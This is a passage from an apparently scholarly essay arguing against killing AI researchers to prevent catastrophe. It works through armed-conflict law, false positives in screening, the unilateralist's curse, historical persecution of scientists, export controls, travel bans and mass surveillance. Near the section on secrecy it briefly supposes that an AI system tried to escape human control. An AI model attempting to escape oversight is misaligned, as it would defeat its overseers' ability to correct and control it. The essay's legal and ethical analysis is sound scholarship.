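The case for the exception also relies on the claim that nuclear scientists are hard to replace. Tsagourias argues that they participate directly in hostilities for this reason, but he gives little evidence beyond Iran's description of two of the dead as "major nuclear scientists". The record of earlier killings gives good reason to doubt the claim. If the scientists were replaceable, this legal argument for killing them fails for the same reason as the practical one.

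A killing that complies with the law of armed conflict can still be illegal because the attack itself was illegal. In General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee said that a state that commits aggression violates the right to life of the people it kills, which would include soldiers. No international court is likely to settle these questions soon, since neither Israel nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court.

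### AI researchers in peacetime and in war

All of Israel's arguments for killing the scientists assume an armed conflict. The competition between American and Chinese AI companies is not an armed conflict, even though people often call it an arms race. The law of armed conflict does not apply in peacetime, so nobody can argue that an AI researcher has lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities. Murder law and the right to life apply instead, and under both, a killing can be justified only if there is an imminent threat to life.

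The law of armed conflict would not protect private attackers, even in wartime. Only members of a country's armed forces, and a few similar groups, have a legal privilege to kill enemy soldiers. If a civilian decided he was at war with the AI industry and killed its scientists, a court would treat him and anyone who joined him in the killings as ordinary murderers.

But if two countries were at war and one was developing AI for its armed forces, the ICRC's three conditions would apply to that country's AI engineers roughly as follows.

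| Condition | Engineer on a commercial AI model | Engineer on a military AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | Usually not met | Met if the system is likely to affect the fighting |
| Direct causation | Not met | Disputed for research; met for work that is part of a specific attack |
| Belligerent nexus | Not met, even if the army later uses the model | Met if the purpose is to harm the enemy |

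The clearest case would be an engineer who adjusts a targeting system while soldiers are using it to choose targets. That engineer is taking part in a specific operation and would probably lose protection from attack even on the ICRC's strict view. An engineer who trained the same system two years earlier would probably keep that protection, because training the system is more like designing a rifle than firing one.

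Lawyers would have the same dispute over AI engineers as over nuclear scientists only if the AI system could decide the war, for example by disabling the enemy's nuclear forces. On Schmitt's approach, the system would also have to be close to completion, and the military would need a workable way to use it. The engineer would have to know its purpose and be doing work that the project could not easily do without. Lawyers who accept an exception for nuclear scientists could then argue that it covers this engineer too, while those who follow the ICRC would reject both exceptions. Even lawyers who accept the exception would have trouble showing that a system was close to completion, because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium that inspectors can weigh.

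The attacking side would also have to decide whether to kill the engineer or attack the equipment. A data centre that served the enemy's armed forces could be a lawful target, and attacking it could be lawful even if civilians who worked there died, provided their deaths were not excessive compared with the military advantage. The attackers would have to count those workers as civilians in that comparison and take precautions to spare them, perhaps by striking at night or giving a warning.

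None of this would cover the people the argument for elimination is mainly about. Their work could be far more dangerous than a targeting system, but it would lack a belligerent nexus because they would not be doing it to harm an enemy. Even during a war, the law would protect them more than it protects an engineer who is helping to aim a missile.

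## Mistakes in choosing targets and abuse of the power to choose

The argument for elimination also requires that those carrying it out can identify the right people. Dangerous people are presumably rare among those with the skill to build advanced AI, so even an honest attempt to identify them would mostly pick out harmless people, and a dishonest attempt could be much worse.

### Finding ten people among 100,000

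Suppose that 100,000 people have the relevant skill, that ten of them would build something catastrophic, and that a test is right 99% of the time for both dangerous and harmless people. The test would flag nearly all of the ten, but it would also flag about 1,000 harmless people (false positives). About 99% of the people flagged would therefore be harmless.

In this example, someone flagged by the test has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous, even though the test is 99% accurate. For even half of the flagged people to be dangerous, the test could wrongly flag no more than one harmless person in 10,000.

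No such test exists. The closest real equivalent is probably the use of polygraphs, or lie detectors, to look for spies among government employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumes that the polygraph works better than the evidence suggests. If examiners set it to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,606 people would fail, 1,598 of them loyal. If examiners set it to limit false alarms, only 41 people would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The second setting would be right about more than 99.5% of the employees but nearly useless for finding spies.

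The same error rates can be applied to the 100,000 people with the skill to build advanced AI:

| Test | Harmless people flagged | Dangerous people flagged | Dangerous people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary test, right 99% of the time | About 1,000 | About 10 | Usually none |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | About 16,000 | 8 | 2 |
| Polygraph set to limit false alarms | About 390 | 2 | 8 |

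The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. It said that if agencies used it at all, a failed test should lead to further investigation, not action against the employee. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, later cut its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

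Predicting who will build a catastrophic AI system would be harder than finding spies, because a spy has usually already acted. The committee thought testing job applicants was harder than testing employees, because it means inferring future behaviour from past behaviour that may be quite different. A researcher's future work also depends on who offers money and chips, and on whether governments forbid it. Scientists measure a test's accuracy by trying it on people whose true condition they know, but they could not check this test that way because nobody has built a superintelligence.

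A defender of elimination could propose testing the flagged people again. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, it would leave about ten harmless people and ten dangerous ones, which is much better than one test alone. The National Research Council thought there were good theoretical reasons to combine tests for spies, but found no serious research on doing so. For AI researchers, both tests would probably draw on the same publications, jobs and friendships, so someone who wrongly looked dangerous on the first would probably look dangerous on the second too.

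Killing the flagged people would not necessarily save everyone, so a utilitarian who accepts all of this cannot simply weigh 1,000 innocent deaths against 8 billion lives saved. Even the 99% test has about a 10% chance of missing at least one of the ten, and other people could take up the work of those it caught.

The killers would also have trouble learning from their mistakes. A dead engineer never builds a superintelligence, whether or not she would have built one, so they can count every death as a success. If she had only been dismissed, her later career might show that the suspicion was foolish, and her employer could reinstate her.

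Real attackers have not used anything like a test to choose their targets. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research group at the US Military Academy, notes that violence against new technologies has tended to fall on people whose role in them is visible. Visibility depends mostly on job titles and media attention. It is probably an even worse guide to who could build a dangerous technology than scientific reputation, which misled the physicists who considered killing Heisenberg.

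### When one person's mistake is enough

Private killers would create a further problem because each would decide alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is about situations in which any member of a group can do something that affects everybody. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits on his Australian estate in 1859. Many people could have done so before him, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

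In their model, everyone wants what is best for all. Each person estimates the value of an action, makes a random error, and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high. But if the action is actually harmful, only somebody whose estimate is much too high will take it, and the larger the group, the more likely it is to contain such a person. This is the unilateralist's curse. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to act, the probability that at least one of them does is

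1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose 500 people are frightened enough of AI to consider killing a researcher. If doing so would be a mistake, and each person has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. On average, five would. To keep the chance of any killing below 5%, each person's chance of error would have to be no more than about one in 10,000.

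This calculation treats the 500 judgements as independent, which they would not be if everyone had read the same essays. Shared errors would leave the average at five, but they would make it less likely that anybody acts and more likely that, if one person does, others make the same mistake.

The curse also appears in experiments. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with about 1,500 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants shared a goal but had different information, and any of them could impose a risky outcome on the rest. They usually did so too often. They were more careful when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, apparently because they did not want sole responsibility for a disaster. Such caution might restrain a head of government considering an assassination. It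 would restrain private attackers less, because many people could attack a researcher, and some of them would want the responsibility.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three ways to lift the curse. The most obvious is for people to share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. A would-be assassin can hardly do this, since asking others about a planned murder could bring in the police, so he hides his plan from the people most likely to correct him.

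Another remedy is for each person to decide as if he were the most optimistic member of the group about the action. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid less than their own estimate of an item's worth, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. In one of the paper's examples, where four people are able to act, each should do so only if the benefit looks at least as large as a typical error in estimating it. In a larger group, the benefit has to look larger still. According to *You can't trust violence*, people who worry about extinction from AI have been "solidly opposed" to attacks on AI companies. Someone who shares their fears but is nearly alone in wanting to kill should suspect that he has overestimated the benefit of killing.

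Under the paper's last remedy, someone who thinks the killing would help can keep believing it, but he leaves the decision to the law, a vote, or his best guess at how a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". They leave open whether everyone affected should vote or only those able to act, but a proposal to murder scientists would lose either vote.

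Deferring to others can also be a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971. He would probably have lost a vote among the officials who could have leaked it. They concede that the historical evidence does not clearly support their principle, since mavericks began much of what people now call progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases a general objection on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

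The objection is fairly persuasive about inventions and leaks, but it does not apply well to killing. Ellsberg gave the public information that it could check and argue about. If he had been wrong about its importance, people could have ignored it, whereas others cannot correct a murderer's mistake once the victim is dead.

The unilateralist's curse applies to building AI as well. If many companies can build a superintelligence and most think it too dangerous, the one that most underestimates the danger may build it anyway. This is a serious argument for a rule that binds every company. It does not support assassination, which would leave the decision to whichever potential assassin is most confident.

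### Who would gain from naming people

A government could avoid the curse by giving one official body the power to choose targets. That body would then need evidence about particular people, and many of those best able to supply it would have something to gain.

The experts who understood a researcher's work well enough to judge it dangerous would often work for a competitor. They could sincerely think that their own laboratory was careful and the rival one reckless, as people at several AI companies seem to, and so name a rival's researchers as dangerous without lying or wanting anyone dead. Large laboratories could also press for a definition of danger that covered anyone training powerful systems without an expensive safety department, which would make researchers at small competitors targets for killing. Critics already accuse large laboratories of favouring regulations that small competitors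 cannot afford.

A foreign government would benefit from the loss of a rival's best engineers whether or not they were dangerous, so it would have little reason to check. A government could also use the same power at home against people it already disliked, which would put critics of AI at risk along with its builders. Lubrano (2026) warns in *A Silent Escalation* against treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security problem after attacks like the one on Altman's home. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that violence would have a similar effect inside the laboratories, where colleagues would band together and begin to suspect anyone who raised concerns.

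The list of people who could build dangerous AI would also grow. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, today's performance would take about 1/180 as much computing power. AI tools that write code also reduce the skill required. The list might at first contain a few thousand specialists and later include anyone with a moderately large budget.

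The test would also become less useful as more people gained the skill. If a million people had it and still only ten were dangerous, the 99% test would flag about 10,000 people, and 999 in every 1,000 of them would be harmless. If the number of dangerous people grew in proportion, the share of flagged people who were harmless would stay the same, but ten times as many innocent people would die.

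### Qian Xuesen

Governments have often tried to identify dangerous scientists, and have usually imposed milder penalties than death. Qian Xuesen, who was born in Shanghai, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US military on rockets during the Second World War. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship. The next year the FBI accused him of having been a Communist, which he denied, and he lost his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him for about two weeks and then restricted his movements for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date.

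The United States let Qian Xuesen leave for China in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held there. He later led China's missile programme. In 1966 China fired a missile with a nuclear warhead, and in 1970 it launched its first satellite.

Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official, reportedly said in 1950 that he would rather shoot Qian than let him leave. Qian had been helping the American military and planning to stay, and he began working on Chinese missiles only after the United States had accused him and treated him as an enemy. The accusation therefore led to the work that a defender of elimination could cite as proof that Kimball was right. Kimball later described forcing Qian out as the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

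It is also unclear how much Qian's death would have delayed China. He was probably the most important scientist in its missile programme, but he had a lot of help. The Soviet Union supplied missiles and advisers in the late 1950s. In 1999 the Chinese government gave medals to 23 leading scientists of its bomb, missile and satellite programmes, including Qian, and most of them had studied abroad.

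### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China. It caught real spies, including Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer convicted in 2021 of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. But many of the cases against academics were about failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions, not spying.

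Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial under the programme. Prosecutors charged him with fraud and false statements over his work with a Chinese university. At the trial, an FBI agent admitted using false information against him. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts in 2022, and judges did not throw out the last of them until 2024.

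*MIT Technology Review* found in December 2021 that nearly 90% of the defendants it could identify in the programme's cases were of Chinese heritage, and that about a quarter had been convicted, though many cases were still open. The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022. It denied that prosecutors had been biased but accepted that many people believed they were.

The programme also frightened scientists who were never charged. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. Still, the programme gave some scientists a reason to take their knowledge to China, which it was meant to prevent.

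### Oppenheimer's hearing

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, lost his security clearance in 1954. A former congressional aide had written to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, revoked the clearance after a four-week hearing.

There was some real evidence against Oppenheimer. Many of his friends and relatives had been Communists, and in 1943 he had given security officers a false account of an approach by a friend about passing information to the Soviet Union. But the panel reviewing his security clearance also considered his opposition to building the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, testified that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission,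 disliked Oppenheimer and had arranged much of the case. The FBI recorded Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and the lawyers could not see some of the secret evidence.

The panel found that Oppenheimer was loyal but recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission agreed by four votes to one. His opponents gained a great deal, because one of the most respected advocates of restraint lost all official influence. If officials had to judge AI researchers, they could likewise count disagreement with the government's plans against a researcher.

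The security system had also missed dangerous people. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the same laboratory, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. British officials had cleared him, and he confessed only in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

### Soviet geneticists

The Soviet Union went furthest. In the 1920s its geneticists were among the best in the world, and the state supported them generously. When the English biologist William Bateson visited their leader, Nikolai Vavilov, in 1925, he found a network of 400 research stations with about 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. Vavilov collected seeds from around the world, hoping to end hunger.

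Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, promised faster results, claiming that chilling seeds before sowing would greatly increase harvests and change the plants' heredity. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) explains that he blamed his failures on enemies, which appealed to Stalin. Stalin also had reason to want someone to blame, since his farm policies had contributed to a famine that killed about six million people.

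Between 1936 and 1938, the state shot 12 of the 52 full members of the agricultural academy on false charges. Its president was among them, and Lysenko took over the post. In 1939 Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent complained to the head of the government that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. The complaint led to Vavilov's arrest in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943. Lysenko took over Vavilov's institute of genetics. One of Vavilov's former students took over his plant institute and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers.

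In 1948 the state banned genetics altogether. Borinskaya and colleagues cite an estimate that several thousand people lost their jobs or rank. Prezent, who had helped accuse Vavilov, became head of biology at Moscow State University. This did not keep him safe for long, and the Communist Party expelled him in 1951.

The Soviet suppression of genetics may be the clearest example of a state stopping a science by removing the people who did it. Genetics did not fully return to Soviet education until after 1964. But suppressing it required control of every university and laboratory in the country, and research continued abroad, where scientists worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. The state also chose its victims for reasons unrelated to danger. Officials suppressed genetics even though it might have helped to feed people. They had planned a similar meeting to condemn quantum physics and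 relativity, and cancelled it only because nuclear research had military value, which protected the physicists who were building the atomic bomb.

### The people who understand the danger best

Selecting people by their ability to build AI would also remove many of those trying to prevent a catastrophe. Stuart Russell, who testified for the Stop AI protester in San Francisco, co-wrote the standard textbook on how to build AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who now warn that AI could cause extinction, developed many of the methods behind today's systems.

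Safety research and AI development overlap. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours was better, hoping to make systems pursue what people want. OpenAI later used a version of the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, so the same research made AI easier to control and much more commercially attractive.

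If 2,000 of the 100,000 skilled people in the earlier example worked on safety, and the test was as accurate for them as for everyone else, it would wrongly flag about 20 of them, or two for every dangerous person. In practice it would probably flag more, because safety researchers study how an AI system might deceive its makers or escape their control, and their notes could look to an outsider like plans for a dangerous project.

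Exempting safety researchers would be hard because nearly every leading laboratory describes its work as a way to make AI safe, and some of the staff clearly mean it. Separating real safety research from the rest would take expert judgment, and the judges would either have the skills that put people on the list or rely on advice from people who do.

### The same power for every state

Waldron's warning that others can use any rule we adopt is especially serious when several governments act on their own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everybody defers to national law, the unilateralist's curse recurs between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of an action will allow it. Suppose ten governments could kill a foreign researcher, and each has an independent 10% chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that it must. The chance that at least one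 does so that year is about 65%. The victim's government might then kill someone in return and claim to be following the same rule.

Giving the decision to an international body would remove this problem in theory. The obvious candidate is the UN Security Council, where China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto a resolution. The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI laboratories, would presumably veto any resolution to kill their own citizens. The council could therefore authorise killings mainly in countries where dangerous AI is less likely to be built.

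### How much courts could help

Courts and legislatures do limit abuse. An American judge acquitted Hu, and he got his laboratory back. Congress kept the Energy Department's use of polygraphs under review. In 2022 the US energy secretary even cancelled the decision against Oppenheimer, on the grounds that the process had been flawed. A defender of elimination could reasonably say that the Soviet Union had no independent courts, and that a democracy with published criteria, defence lawyers and appeals would do far better.

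It would do better, but much of this protection comes from correcting mistakes afterwards. The government cleared Oppenheimer's name 55 years after he died, and Hu could return to work only because he was still alive.

Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death* (2014) that at least 4% of the people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent. Defendants in these cases have lawyers, juries and years of appeals, and the courts know that a mistake may be fatal. These trials are about crimes that have already happened, and a court that had to predict crimes would probably make many more mistakes. If the evidence was secret or the accused lived abroad, the defence might have no chance to answer it.

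Courts are much better at deciding whether someone has broken a law. The National Research Council found a similar difference with polygraphs, which work well above chance when examiners ask about a specific incident but are less reliable for general screening. If a law forbade training AI systems above a certain size, prosecutors could use electricity records, chip purchases and witnesses to show that someone had broken it. The base-rate problem would be far less severe because the court would be judging one person on direct evidence instead of searching through 100,000 people, but a state that already had that person in court would have no need to kill him.

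## Legal restrictions on people with dangerous knowledge

Anyone who argues for killing AI researchers has to show that no milder measure would work. For decades, governments have forbidden scientists to publish what they know, required them to get licences to share it, stopped them from travelling, and occasionally imprisoned them. These measures range from barely affecting a person's life to nearly ruining it, so they need very different justifications.

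### Secrecy

The Atomic Energy Act contains the strictest US rule on dangerous information. It defines "restricted data" as all information about designing or making nuclear weapons, producing the special material they need, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. *Born Classified* (Goodale, 1979) explains that the government considered such information secret from the start, even if a private person had worked it out, so officials did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked it. A court can forbid its publication, and anyone who shares it to harm the United States can go to prison for life.

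The government tested this theory in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine that planned to print an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had little scientific training and said he had relied on public sources and interviews. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin forbade publication. He did not believe that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would infringe its freedom of speech, while wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Warren based his decision on the size of the stakes, with very little evidence that the article would make annihilation more likely.

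To protect the secret, the government withheld more and more information. According to EBSCO, officials censored legal briefs. They also reclassified technical reports on hydrogen bombs and closed the public library at Los Alamos where an investigator had found the reports. The magazine asked the District Court to lift the order, arguing that the secret was already public. Warren refused, and gave some of his reasons in a classified opinion that the defendants could not read.

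In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a bomb, so the order probably prevented very little. No appeals court ruled on the order, so it is still unclear whether the government can constitutionally suppress what private people discover for themselves.

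A similar law for AI would cover work that thousands of people do every day, most of it harmless. It would also face First Amendment objections, since American courts presume that an order against publishing is unconstitutional. An appeal court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, says it helped to establish the principle that "code is speech". That claim is slightly overstated, because in the best-known case over those controls, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a different appeal court withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide again.

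Secrecy can also hide the reasons for a ban. Morland wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. If the law classified evidence that an AI system had tried to escape human control, voters and legislators would not see it. Defenders of secrecy can reply that a rule may be narrow, covering only instructions for making a pathogen, for example. People can also agree to keep secrets when they take a job, as intelligence officers do, and holding them to that promise is much easier to justify than silencing a magazine.

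### Licences to share technology

A licensing rule lets people share what they know only with recipients the government approves. The United States applies such a rule even to conversations inside the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). A company therefore needs permission to show a controlled design to a Chinese engineer in California, as if it were sending the design to China.

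The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides on the applications. Congress has exempted its export decisions from the usual court review, so a refused applicant has little chance of overturning a decision unless it violates the Constitution. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are exempt from the rule, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Published information and most fundamental research are exempt too. The exemption for published information is a fairly good answer to the objection from academic freedom, because a professor can teach published methods to students from anywhere. It would be a much worse answer if the government began to treat AI research itself as too dangerous to publish.

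The objection from equal treatment is harder to answer because the rule sorts people by nationality. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the separate American rules for weapons go further and count every citizenship a person has ever held. Someone born in Iran who is now a Canadian citizen counts only as Canadian under the ordinary rule but also as Iranian under the weapons rules. The usual defence is that a government has more power over its own citizens, for example through relatives who still live in the country. That is sometimes true, but nationality is still a crude guide. In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes the engineer as a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States. The deemed-export rule would not have applied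 to a permanent resident.

A less crude system would be based on what a person does and has access to. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that AI companies check most employees only briefly, review the foreign contacts of those who work with unreleased models, and thoroughly investigate the few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or switch off its safeguards. In some cases, the weapons rules already let a company screen an employee for regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with foreign agents instead of relying on nationality alone.

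Excluding foreigners would also deprive the United States of many leading AI researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that in 2023 about 70% of the leading AI researchers in the country were born or educated abroad. The Federation of American Scientists points out that if the government rejects a grant proposal on security grounds, the applicant still has the idea and now has a reason to offer it to another country. Qian Xuesen took his expertise in rocketry to China after the United States deported him.

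### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department extended this kind of control to the use of AI models. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, even those in the United States. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order followed reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

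Two weeks later, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. According to Just Security, the department lifted the controls on 30 June. However, The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported that Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions after that date.

Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority for it plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog casts doubt on whether access to a model counts as an export, since a foreigner who types a question to a model on an American server does not receive the software. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, according to War on the Rocks.

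The main virtue of lawful force is that people can read the rule beforehand and obey it. Even if the order was legal, it lacked this virtue, because it came in an unpublished letter to one company. The government may have had good reasons to act quickly, but if officials can cut off hundreds of engineers from their work overnight, they ought at least to publish the order soon afterwards and let a court examine it.

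### Americans who help foreign chipmakers

Export controls usually apply to goods, but one American rule restricts what people may do. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* forbids Americans anywhere in the world to support certain weapons programmes without a licence, even if no American product is involved. "Support" includes any job or service that the person knows may assist the programme. For chemical and biological weapons, the rule applies to every country.

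In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to people who support the production of advanced chips in China, on the grounds that such chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Within days the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 Chinese chip companies, whose jobs were now in doubt.

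The department narrowed the rule a year later. It now applies to people who authorise shipments of the relevant equipment, deliver it or service it, but not to those who do clerical work. It also exempts Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a company based in China or another restricted country owns a majority of the employer. An American engineer may therefore need a licence to repair a machine for a Chinese employer but not for a Dutch one, although the Dutch employer must follow separate export rules. By default, officials refuse applications involving companies with headquarters in China.

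It is hard to tell how much the rule achieved, because it took effect alongside controls on the machines themselves. By August 2023, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was producing more advanced chips than many people expected, for use in a new Huawei phone. The rule also gave some people a reason to give up their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC after a long career in California, had done so by 2025.

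Still, this is a reasonable model for controlling people. The government published the rule, invited comments, and then corrected some of its excesses. The rule covers particular acts, so anyone can comply by declining the work. It does not penalize an engineer with the same knowledge who teaches at a university or retires.

### Permission to travel

China has gone further by restricting its AI experts' travel. In 2025 the authorities reportedly told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The sources are anonymous and the government has not explained the policy, so it is unclear how many people it affects. Those affected reportedly include founders,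 researchers and executives, whom officials choose for their importance to the country as well as their rank.

In September the authorities began to require approval for travel by the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The relatives presumably know nothing useful about chips, but an executive is less likely to stay abroad while his family is at home. This makes the relatives something close to hostages.

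China also has a published rule, in force since 15 September 2026. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that people who endanger national security by committing crimes abroad can lose the right to leave China for six months to three years after they return. The authorities can also stop people from leaving if they have broken the rules on exporting technology and this endangers industrial or technological security. The internet regulator said ordinary travellers need not worry. These exit bans respond to something a person has done, though "endangers security" is vague enough to cover a great deal, whereas the approval requirement applies to people solely because of their AI expertise.

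The policy may well keep some knowledge in China, but it will also make Chinese companies less attractive to work for. Ambitious engineers now have a reason to leave early in their careers, before anyone notices them. Those already abroad have a reason not to return. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that "these might be one way journeys".

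Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone may leave any country, including their own, unless a restriction is lawful and necessary for a purpose such as national security. In 1999 the Human Rights Committee said that a state may not keep someone in the country merely because he knows state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), after officials had for years refused a passport to a former employee of a rocket design bureau. The court pointed out that he could have passed on secrets in many ways without going abroad. That argument must be even stronger for AI, because an engineer can email a method anywhere.

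A government that regards AI researchers as strategic assets might also want to guard them. Frazier (2025) suggests an American scheme modelled on witness protection in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* If researchers could join and leave freely, such a scheme would restrict their freedom very little. But guards could also stop a researcher from leaving, so the freedom to leave would need legal protection.

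### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology let almost anybody cause a catastrophe. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball" that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, physicists could have discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. In that world, a single suicidal person could destroy a city, and a very small share of people would always be willing to do it.

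The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve serious problems of coordination between states.
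3. People's motives vary widely, and some people would act destructively even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

To show how far prevention might have to go, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record all the time. Software analyzes the recordings and, if it detects something suspicious, alerts a "freedom officer", who reviews the recording and decides what to do. Bostrom calculated that at $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. For today's 8 billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year.

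The Orwellian names suggest that Bostrom was not recommending the surveillance he described. One reader of the draft still urged him, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, to reconsider the passage before publication. Bostrom warned that surveillance could help despots stay in power and let officials enforce political or religious orthodoxy, and that a world government could turn oppressive with no rival state to restrain it. A commenter under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* notes that he calls the hypothesis only a reason in favour of surveillance, with a strength "roughly proportional to the probability" that the hypothesis is true. This modest claim is easy to accept, but it leaves open whether the reasons against surveillance are stronger.

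The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), is sceptical of the premise that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Surveillance might also increase the number of people who want to destroy the society that watches them. Even if a system wrongly flagged only one person in a million each day, that would be 8,000 daily false alarms worldwide. This is tolerable if an officer only looks at a recording, but disastrous if he can order an arrest or a killing.

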